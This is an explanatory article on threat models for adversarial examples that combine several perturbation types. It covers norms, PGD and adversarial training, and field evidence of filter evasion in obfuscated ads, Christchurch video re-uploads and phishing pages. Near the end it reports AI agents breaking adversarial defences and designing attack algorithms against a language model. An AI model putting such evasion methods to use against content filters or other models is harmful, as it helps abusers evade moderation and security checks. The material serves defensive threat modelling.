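# Threat models for adversarial examples that combine several perturbation types or norms

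## Adversarial examples, threat models and kinds of perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might slightly change the pixel values in a photograph of a dog so that a person still sees a dog, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it "cat". The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the problem back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 other researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Biggio, independently found that they could construct such inputs efficiently using a model's gradients, and Szegedy's group named them adversarial examples.

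A perturbation is the alteration made to an input. A perturbation type is a family of permitted changes, such as faint pixel noise or rotation, and a budget is the maximum size of a perturbation of that type. Most research allows the attacker a single type with a single budget. Allowing several types raises further questions, such as whether the attacker may apply more than one to the same input.

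### The three parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence without one makes no scientific claim. Any claim that it is robust is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. They also argue that an attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within the stated threat model, though an attack with a different kind of noise may still show that the defence has little practical use. For example, a rotated image does not refute a claim of robustness to pixel noise up to a certain size unless the threat model also permits rotation. For similar reasons, success rates obtained under different threat models are not comparable, as the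 survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out for attacks on robots and other embodied systems.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. In some settings, only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as benign and gains nothing if it classifies a benign program as malicious.

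An attacker's knowledge depends mostly on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final label. NIST classifies cases in between, such as a known architecture with unknown parameters, as gray-box attacks. Restricting attackers to black-box access gives limited protection, because they can estimate gradients from queries or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on a secret design.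 A model that truly withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

The permitted changes are the part that several perturbation types complicate, and they need more exact definitions.

### Measuring pixel noise with norms

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Additive noise is a second list, δ, of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and the choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small.

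The table gives the sizes, in the four usual norms, of two perturbations of a toy image with four pixel values. The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) changes two of the values, while (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) spreads the change evenly over all four.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries that change | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.8 |
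| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √0.16 = 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the number of pixels it changes, but the literature treats it as one. The first perturbation is smaller than the second in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 allows the second but not the first, while an ℓ1 budget of 0.75 allows the first but not the second. The set of all perturbations within a budget ε in a given norm is called a ball of radius ε, whatever its shape. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel slightly, whereas an ℓ0 attacker may change a few pixels by as much as the range of pixel values allows.

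The case for norm balls rests on the assumption that a small enough change in the chosen norm leaves the true class unchanged. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited and a poor match for real attackers. They defend it as a well-defined minimum test, because a model that fails under norm-bounded noise will almost certainly fail under more realistic perturbations. A model that withstands such noise may still fail under those perturbations.

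### Spatial and semantic changes

Spatial perturbations move pixels around instead of adding to their values. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied the plainest kind, a rotation by an angle θ about the centre of the image followed by a shift. A pixel at position (u, v) lands at

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a  
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical shifts. The whole perturbation thus has three parameters, and the budget is a range for each. Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 30° of rotation and shifts of about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes. They then tried a grid of rotations and shifts on every test image and counted the image as lost if any of them fooled the model. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier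 fell from 93% to 3%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it fell from 76% to 31%.

Norms measure such changes poorly. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change under any norm, but a person would hardly notice it. An ℓ∞ budget small enough to keep noise faint therefore excludes most rotations and shifts, so a threat model has to list them as a separate type. *Lost in Translation* (2024), whose tests include large image models such as DINOv2, reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic transformations.

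Warping is a more flexible spatial change. Engstrom and colleagues describe a version that Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, in which each pixel gets its own displacement, the displacements must vary smoothly over the image, and an optimiser picks the ones most likely to cause an error. The attacker has far more parameters to set than in a rotation, and needs gradients or an estimate of them to do so.

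Semantic perturbations alter image properties that people have ordinary words for. A hue change turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. Saturation scales how far each colour lies from grey, while contrast stretches or squeezes the pixel values about their average. A brightness change can simply add the same amount to every value. Each of these has one parameter for the whole image, so the natural budget is again a range. These changes can also be large when measured by ℓp norms. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it only a little lighter, but the change has an ℓ1 norm of about 307 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, which is more than six times the budget of 4/255 that Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set for pixel noise on the same images.

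What counts as one perturbation type is partly a convention. A rotation with a shift is two operations, and Engstrom and colleagues separately counted the images for which only the combination could fool the classifier. Tramèr and Boneh treat the pair as a single type. Either choice is defensible, but a threat model has to specify one, because the choice determines whether an attack counts as using one type or two.

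### Projected gradient descent

An attack searches the permitted changes for one that makes the model fail. For norm-bounded noise, the standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) promoted it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. For an image x with correct label y and an ℓ∞ budget ε, PGD runs as follows.

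1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball, so that every entry lies between −ε and ε.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the loss L, a number that is high when the output fits the correct label badly. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
3. Move every entry of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
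4. Project: if δ has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. For ℓ∞ this only means cutting each entry back to the range from −ε to ε. Pixel values must also stay within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Optionally, start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In one line, with the notation of Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, slightly simplified, the update is

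δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Suppose one entry of δ is +5 and its gradient stays positive. The next step takes it to +7. The step after that would take it to +9, so the projection cuts it back to +8, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. Despite its name, the method ascends the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. For other norms, the order of the steps is the same, but the move and the projection change. In ℓ2, for example, the move follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

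PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture was about ℓ∞ noise and does not carry over to rotations. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface for rotations has many local peaks where gradient steps get stuck, and that plain enumeration worked much better. Enumeration needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. If a threat model includes both ℓ∞ noise and rotations, restricting the attacker to black-box access therefore rules out ordinary PGD but still allows the spatial attack.

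### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation, which matters more but is usually intractable to compute exactly. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model at a budget of ε = 8. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The three attacks were allowed the same perturbations and differed only in how thoroughly they searched them.

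In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked inputs generated as it trains. For each batch of images, the procedure runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a minimum over a maximum: the attack maximizes the loss over the permitted perturbations, and training adjusts the parameters to minimize that maximum loss. NIST still counts adversarial training among the few defences that have proven resilient, though it requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The network with 87.3% accuracy above, for example, reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Because training uses only perturbations from the permitted set, it does not directly prepare the model to withstand others.

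### Robustness to one type says little about another

Tramèr and Boneh adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 4/255 and tested it on 1,000 images. It classified 92.0% of the clean images correctly, and 71.0% under ℓ∞ noise. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between that noise and ℓ1 noise with a budget of 2000/255, accuracy fell to 16.4%. Accuracy was also 16.4% under the ℓ1 attack alone, so every image the model classified correctly under that attack was also classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.

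So little carries over because neither budget's set of allowed perturbations contains the other, and their overlap is tiny. An ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, is enough to move seven pixel values from one end of their range to the other, and each of those changes is about 64 times the ℓ∞ limit for a single value. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget on all 3,072 values has an ℓ1 norm of about 48, which is about six times the ℓ1 budget.

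These 2019 results cover one architecture and one pair of budgets, so they don't show how well current defences perform. The failure is also asymmetric. A model that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ1 noise had 66.2% robust accuracy against ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% against ℓ∞ attacks. Robustness to one type therefore sometimes carries over to another, but how much depends on the pair and the direction. It is safest to treat robust accuracy for one perturbation type as no evidence about another until the other has been tested. Training on both types helped but did not close the gap, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting.

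### The choosing attacker and the mixing attacker

The attacker in that experiment was a choosing attacker, one who has several perturbation types (two in this case) but uses only one on any given input. The corresponding threat model is the union threat model, the set of all inputs reachable with any one of the listed types. Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that withstand every listed type when each is applied alone. A mixing attacker may use two or more types on the same input, which produces a mixed attack.

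Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog, and the permitted changes are faint ℓ∞ noise and rotation by up to 30°. The choosing attacker can either add noise to the upright photograph or rotate it by 20° without noise, and can choose differently for each photograph. The mixing attacker can rotate the photograph by 12° and then add noise. The resulting image lies outside the union threat model because it differs from the original by far more than the noise budget allows, and no rotation alone produces it. A model could be robust to noise alone and to rotation alone and still misclassify this image.

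An attacker who can mix perturbation types, and may also leave one type out, has every option open to an attacker who must choose a single type, and more. Accuracy against the best possible mixed attack therefore cannot exceed union accuracy. The gap depends on how the types are combined, especially on whether each type keeps its whole budget or they must share one. Union accuracy counts an image as lost if any single type defeats the model on it, which assumes that the attacker can find out which type works. This is trivial with white-box access or a few queries. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback has to commit to a type in advance, and will succeed less often than union accuracy suggests.

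The mixed attacks of a multi-perturbation threat model combine changes to a single input, and they have one goal, a wrong answer from the model. This differs from combining attacks that have different goals. NIST classes evasion, the making of adversarial examples, as a violation of a system's integrity, and the extraction of training data as a compromise of privacy. Somebody who fools a face-recognition system and also recovers photographs from its training set has carried out two attacks, each with its own measure of success, and the second does not enlarge the set of altered images that the first may use. Attacks with different goals can still help one another. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples to improve membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training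 data. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the accuracy of the inference rose from 0.664 to 0.851. Adversarial examples helped because the amount of noise needed to change the model's answer gives a clue to whether the model had trained on that image. Liu, Li and colleagues call this attack composition, which is easy to confuse with the composition of perturbations.

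## Finding out what real attackers have been seen to combine

Some real attackers combine several manipulations in one input. The clearest evidence comes from pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media, where researchers counted 816 images with at least three kinds of manipulation each. Most other records are harder to use because they list the manipulations used across many images or web pages without showing which ones occurred together.

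A list of the manipulations an attacker used fits both an attacker who chooses one per input and an attacker who mixes several. Suppose a moderator finds 100 altered copies of a banned photograph and reports that the uploader used blurring and rotation. If 50 copies are blurred and the other 50 are rotated, the uploader chose one manipulation per copy, and the union threat model covers everything they did. If all 100 copies are both blurred and rotated, the uploader mixed the two. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the report also gives the number of manipulations per copy.

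### Obfuscated advertisements on Chinese social media

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied images that advertise pornography, gambling sites and similar businesses on platforms that forbid explicit content. Each image has to attract viewers and show them a contact, such as a web address or QR code, without triggering the platform's filter. The advertiser can distort the picture heavily as long as people still recognise what it shows.

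From March to July 2018, the researchers' crawler repeatedly visited the 150 latest posts in each of the 63 most active forums on Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese discussion site, to catch images before moderators deleted them. In July and August it also collected images from comments under popular posts on the microblogging site Sina Weibo. The two crawls produced 4.04 million images, 94% of them from Tieba. The researchers then searched the images with Malèna, a three-step detector they had built.

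1. It keeps only images that contain text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs a contact.
2. It finds the people in the image and checks each one separately for explicit content, so that distortions elsewhere in the picture have less influence.
3. It runs the explicit images through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps those that at least one of the four misses.

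This left 4,353 images, about one in 930. Some of these may be false alarms, because on a test set of 500 hand-labelled images, Malèna found 212 of the 250 obfuscated advertisements but wrongly flagged 21 other images. Yuan and colleagues sorted the manipulations into seven categories.

| Manipulation | Images | Share of the 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 49% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 35% |
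| Rotation | 1,083 | 25% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19% |
| Colour changes, such as conversion to greyscale | 160 | 4% |
| Overlaid texture | 132 | 3% |
| Transparency, usually over another image | 46 | 1% |

The shares total well over 100% because some images count in several rows. The researchers report that 816 images contained at least three types of manipulation, which is direct evidence of mixing. They give no figure for images with exactly two types and do not say which types occurred together.

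If the count of 816 heavily altered images uses the same seven categories, the table does narrow down the combinations. At most 160 + 132 + 46 = 338 images can contain any of the three rare types, so at least 816 − 338 = 478 of the heavily altered images must contain three or four of the common types (noise, covering, rotation and blurring). Any three of those four include noise or blurring as well as rotation or covering. At least 478 advertisements therefore combined a change to pixel values across the picture with a rotation or a covered area.

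The figures are not fully consistent, however. The paper gives the share of heavily altered images as 19.8%, but 816 out of 4,353 is 18.7%. The seven counts in the table add up to 5,897, and the 816 images account for at least 2,448 of these. That leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 images, so at least 88 images have none of the seven manipulations. These may be false alarms, or the researchers may have calculated the share from a smaller total, since 816 is 19.8% of about 4,120. Either way, hundreds of images carried several manipulations, but a threat model should cite the share as "nearly a fifth" rather than 19.8%.

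In slides for a talk on the paper, Yuan and colleagues label the parts of one such image. It has added noise, an abnormal shape, a transparent box and strips of colour, as well as the advertiser's message.

The same study also contains evidence that attackers choose among manipulations. The largest advertising campaign it identified used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture. The organisers protected these variants with noise, blurring, covering, transparency and conversion to greyscale, and evidently varied the manipulations from one upload to the next. The paper does not report how many manipulations each variant carried, so the variants alone are not evidence that the organisers combined manipulations within an image. Campaigns like this one show why a threat model may need to let the attacker both combine manipulations and change the combination from image to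 image.

#### How the detectors performed

Of the 4,353 images, Yahoo's detector caught the most, at 39.7%, and Clarifai's caught the fewest, at 28.5%. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. These results overstate how well obfuscation works in general, because the sample excluded images that all four detectors caught.

They also do not show that combining manipulations helped. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues applied five of the manipulations to 250 ordinary pornographic images, one at a time and at four settings each. Each manipulation made the Google and Yahoo detectors less reliable at suitable settings. The researchers did not test combinations, so an advertiser who used three manipulations may have needed only one.

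Detectors have changed since 2018, but simple manipulations still affect them. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services under seven simple transformations, with a larger set of tests on OpenAI's service. Low or moderate strengths of these transformations changed many of that service's decisions, though robustness varied considerably between kinds of harmful content. Researchers made these alterations, so the results don't show what attackers do.

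#### No sign of faint noise

The noise in the advertisements was plainly visible. Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with almost imperceptible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check whether Malèna could have found such images, they made 200 of them with a standard optimisation attack on Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, while Malèna caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of manipulations and did not compute gradients. The 2,130 images with added noise are therefore weak evidence for including ℓ∞ noise at a budget of 8/255 in a threat model, even though both are called noise.

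#### Manipulations aimed at different systems

Advertisers also disguised their contact details. In more than 200 images, they replaced sensitive words, such as the name of a messaging app, with slang, similar-sounding characters or emoji. A standard open-source scanner failed to read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the sample, although WeChat's scanner could read them.

When an image contains a blurred body and a disguised QR code, the blur interferes with a classifier of explicit content, while the disguise interferes with a reader of text or codes. Whether this counts as mixing depends on the target specified in the threat model. Both manipulations count if the target is the platform's whole filtering process, but if it is the classifier alone, only manipulations that could affect the classifier's output count.

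### Re-uploads of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said that in the first 24 hours it removed 1.5 million copies of the video, 1.2 million of them at upload and the other 300,000 after they had got past the upload checks. It also counted more than 800 visually distinct versions.

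In such a case, software does much of the filtering by comparing each upload with copies that moderators have already identified. An edit evades this filtering if the new copy no longer matches but people can still watch it. This differs from fooling a classifier that has to recognise violence in a video it has never seen, but the question of what attackers combine is the same.

The 800 versions are evidence that the copies differed, but not of how many edits each copy carried. People who can apply or leave out each of ten edits can produce 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different altered versions, most of them mixtures. But people can also produce hundreds of versions with a single kind of edit if they apply it by different amounts, as when each uploader crops the picture a little differently.

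Facebook gave two explanations for the variety. Soon after the attack, it said a core group had worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat its detection. In May 2019, it said that people had not always shared edited versions intentionally. Both can be true, since a small group could have edited the video on purpose while many others passed on altered copies. The figure of 800 does not distinguish edits meant to defeat detection from other edits.

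This matters particularly for mixtures because people can make them by accident. Someone who films a screen with a phone may crop, tilt, blur and recolour the picture without thinking about the filter. The resulting copy combines spatial and colour changes, and may well be hard to match. Such copies are good evidence that a filter will encounter these combinations, but weak evidence that an attacker would build them deliberately.

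### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. Some detectors take a screenshot of a page, compare its logo or layout with those of well-known companies, and flag the page if it looks like a company's but has the wrong web address. A phisher can evade such a detector by changing the page's appearance, but victims must still trust the page.

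Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for signs that attackers use the methods of academic research. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures and harms, and found no evidence that any real incident stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that runs a deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which human experts had to sort.

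The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques people have known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages from the case study that it describes as "evasive". The techniques include changing the style of the company's name and stretching its logo. Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy, who co-wrote the paper, also spoke about their study of evasive phishing sites at a security conference in 2023. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, which introduces the talk, mentions 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

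A list of eleven tactics found across a sample of pages does not show whether phishers combine tactics on a single page. The 800 versions of a video have the same limitation. One page with both a restyled name and a stretched logo would add the same two tactics to the list as two pages with one each. Someone who wants to justify a mixed threat model from this case needs the number of tactics on each page, which they can check against the 100 screenshots.

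The slides by Apruzzese and colleagues end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. That caution is appropriate because a page does not record how its author arrived at its appearance. The case supports including simple visual changes in a threat model for phishing, but it is much weaker evidence for an attacker who optimises several perturbations together.

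#### A larger sample from 2021 to 2023

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They started with 15.7 million links shared between July 2021 and July 2023 by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security firms, banks and internet providers. Their crawler opened 6.1 million of these. After filtering and limiting the number of similar pages, they had 451,514 phishing pages that imitated 270 brands.

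The researchers ran several detectors on these pages. For each of six detectors, they drew 1,000 missed pages at random and examined them by hand. They published counts of the reasons for failure for the four detectors that rely on logos. One of these, Phishpedia, finds the logo in a screenshot and compares it with a list of known logos. Of the 1,000 pages it missed, 264 had a logo that looked similar to the real one. The other 736 had visible differences, including an outdated logo on 194 pages, a changed logo background on 157 and no logo at all on 88.

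These categories add up to exactly 1,000, as they do for two of the other three logo-based detectors. For the third, PhishIntention, they add up to 994. So the researchers appear to have given each page a single label, even if it had several manipulations. The paper includes a fake Facebook login page from the sample on which the phisher had written the company's name in capital letters and also changed the font. The count has separate categories for a change of case and a change of font, but this page could have gone into only one of them. The sample therefore contains at least one mild case of mixing, but we can't tell from the counts how common mixing was.

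The variety between pages is also limited evidence that phishers chose among several manipulations, because the sample combines the work of many phishers, each of whom may have known only one. In the advertising campaign with 1,238 variants of one picture, by contrast, the same people probably had several manipulations available.

Ji and colleagues also suggest that some phishers may be developing ways to lower a logo's similarity score below a detector's threshold while keeping the logo convincing. Of the 206 Phishpedia failures they analysed more closely, 190 had scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. However, Phishpedia missed these pages because they scored below the threshold, and logos that resemble the originals would tend to score fairly close to it anyway. Ordinary differences in image quality or design could produce the same pattern, so the scores do not establish that anyone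 optimised the logos.

### What Google's researchers report

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) say that the obfuscations in their benchmark resemble ones they have seen attackers use against Google's image policy classifiers. They work at Google and Google DeepMind, some of them in the team responsible for ad safety, so they are in a good position to know. Their statement extends the evidence beyond Chinese platforms, but they give no count of attacks and do not say how often one image carried several manipulations. They also write that attackers manipulate images daily and at scale, but they cite *Stealthy Porn* for this, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence on that point.

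The benchmark is a simulation. Stimberg and colleagues applied 22 obfuscations to ImageNet photographs and tested how well models sorted them into 16 broad classes. They tuned each obfuscation to be as damaging as possible to one model, then checked 50 sample images and accepted the settings only if at most two had become unrecognisable. Attackers did not choose the photographs, the settings or the frequencies, so the results don't measure how often real attackers combine obfuscations.

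The benchmark does, however, include mixtures by design. The researchers describe the obfuscations as combinations of operations found in ordinary image-editing software, including geometric changes, colour changes and blending with other pictures. They reserved three obfuscations to test models that had not trained on them. One combines an overlaid pattern with a colour change, and another combines a change of perspective with insertion into another photograph. The latter was the most damaging of all the obfuscations for three of the model families they tested.

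An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all three test obfuscations. This is the rule for union accuracy, although the score also weights the classes equally. The simulated attacker therefore chooses one obfuscation from a list, but some items on the list are already mixtures. Whether this counts as mixing depends on how the threat model defines its perturbation types, as it does for a rotation and a shift. Such a benchmark tests only the combinations that its designers thought of, and leaves out any others that an attacker could make from the same operations.

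The benchmark supports the view that norm-bounded noise is a poor substitute for such manipulations. When Stimberg and colleagues adversarially trained models on ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 4/255, the models became less accurate on the obfuscated images.

### What field samples miss

All of these samples depend on somebody noticing the attack. In the study of advertisements, Malèna had to find text or a QR code, then a person, then explicit content. In the test on labelled images, it missed 38 of 250 advertisements, mostly because it failed to detect the text. An advertisement with so many manipulations that Malèna could no longer find a person would not appear in the results, so the count of 816 may leave out some of the heaviest mixtures. The requirement that an image get past at least one of four detectors may have the opposite effect, because it removes unsuccessful attempts. If these tended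 to involve only one manipulation, mixing will look more common in the sample than among all uploads.

The phishing samples have similar gaps. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages on which a detector was uncertain, so they would have missed phishing pages that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate, which are more successful attacks. Ji and colleagues relied on reported links, most of which no longer worked when the crawler tried them. They also kept only groups of more than 20 similar screenshots, which excludes unusual pages that a phisher made for a few victims.

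Reports from intended victims can reveal attacks that filters miss. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer in place. Such a sample fills only part of the gap, because a recipient who believes a message has no reason to report it.

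It is also hard to conclude much from the absence of faint, optimised noise in these records. Malèna caught 196 of 200 such images in the researchers' test, which makes it less likely that it missed many in the crawl. However, that test used one attack on one detector, and the crawl covered two Chinese platforms in 2018. Yuan and colleagues point out that strict censorship gives advertisers in China a particular reason to obfuscate. They found only six obfuscated advertisements among about 80,000 images on Twitter. The share of mixed images on Tieba and Weibo is therefore a poor estimate of the share elsewhere.

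Finally, an edit does not prove an intention to evade. A phisher may use an outdated logo because they copied an old version of the company's website. Even a deliberate edit may have another purpose. Yuan and colleagues found that some advertisers took other people's advertisements and erased the original contact details, apparently to compete with the original advertisers. They may have covered part of such an image to hide a rival's QR code rather than to fool a classifier.

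Repeatedly distorting the same picture within one campaign is better evidence of intent, because an advertiser who only wanted an attractive image would have little reason to make hundreds of damaged versions. If investigators have the original picture, they can also remove each manipulation in turn and check whether the detector then catches the image. This would show which manipulations helped the image evade detection, but not whether the attacker knew that they did.

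## Judging whether attackers would be able and motivated to mix perturbations

Field samples include only the attacks that somebody noticed, but a threat model also has to cover attacks that nobody has seen yet. Its author therefore has to judge whether attackers could mix perturbations and, separately, whether they would want to. Attackers can usually combine simple edits, since anyone with an image editor can blur and rotate the same picture. Their motive is harder to establish, because one easy change is often enough, and a second has to help in enough cases to justify the extra work and any harm to the item's value.

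### What an attacker needs in order to mix

What an attacker needs depends on how they pick the changes. Someone who always crops, blurs and recolours a picture by the same amounts needs no access to the model and hardly any skill. Someone who adjusts the amounts until a version gets through needs feedback but not gradients, and the feedback may be as little as seeing whether a post stays up. Adding optimised ℓ∞ noise to a rotated picture requires the model's gradients, enough queries to estimate them, or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

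Searching for a good mixture also takes more queries than searching for a good single edit. If each of three edits has ten settings, an attacker can try every edit on its own in 30 queries, but trying every combination of all three takes 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10). The attacker may need fewer, because the search can stop at the first success. A platform that blocks accounts after a few rejected uploads still makes this search much harder.

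Some systems, such as network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of attack in a network's traffic, give attackers almost no feedback. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of these detectors against three gradient attacks. They call white-box access "highly unrealistic" in real deployments, because outsiders can neither see nor query these internal systems, but they gave the attacker gradients anyway as a deliberately harsh test. Their results are useful for comparing models, but they are not evidence that an intruder could optimise even one perturbation against a deployed detector, let alone a mixture.

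An attacker without feedback may still combine simple changes in case one fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose that blurring alone gets 40% of pictures past a filter, rotation alone gets 30% past, the two chances are independent, and neither edit undoes the other. Applying both edits to every picture then gets 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% past. An attacker with feedback can reach the same 58% by trying the edits one at a time, and each picture that passes then has only one edit. A lack of feedback therefore makes optimised mixtures harder but gives the attacker a reason to combine simple changes.

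Malware detection can offer attackers much better access. Gmail scans attachments for known signatures, identifies each file's type, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the models that identify file types, Magika, is open source. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that Gmail was running Magika with the parameters Google had published, so an attacker could compute its gradients on their own computer. The researchers fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing just 13 bytes of a malicious file. Working with Gmail staff, they also showed that such files could get past the whole pipeline. Google has since deployed a defence the researchers developed, against which a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. This was an authorised test, so it doesn't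 show what criminals do, but it does show that white-box access to part of a production system can be realistic.

### How far AI has lowered the skill needed

Gradient-based attacks used to require a specialist, but language models can now do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. It includes 51 defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if the attack cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

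| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents together | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had reported a best rate of 21% on real defences in their March 2025 preprint, so the best rate rose considerably within months. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 rates probably understate what current models can do. However, some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training.

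The benchmark permits only ℓ∞ noise, so it does not measure skill at mixing perturbations. But it suggests that a threat model should no longer exclude an attack only because few people know how to program it. In *Claudini* (2026), other AI agents designed new attack algorithms that succeeded in up to 80% of attempts against one language model, while existing algorithms succeeded in at most 50%. These attacks manipulate text prompts, not images.

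*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to automated mixing. The researchers had language models steer three attack methods and then blended the results. One method spreads noise over the whole image, one changes a few pixels and one warps the image. They tested the blend on 710 fake images, using gradients from two deepfake detectors to attack a third. It fooled the third detector on 39.6% of the images, compared with 19.6% for the best rival attack. A plain average of the three perturbations, without the steering, fooled it on only 1.0%, so the choice of settings and proportions matters a great deal.

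This is limited evidence for mixing. Lee and colleagues restricted the final blend to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a threat model with ℓ∞ noise alone already covers it, even though one of the ingredients was a warp. They compared the blend with other attacks but not with each of its three ingredients alone. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the full system's images scored 0.70 and the plain average's scored 0.96, so some of the gain may come from larger changes. Finally, the system chose the blend using the third detector's confidence scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image, which few real platforms would allow.

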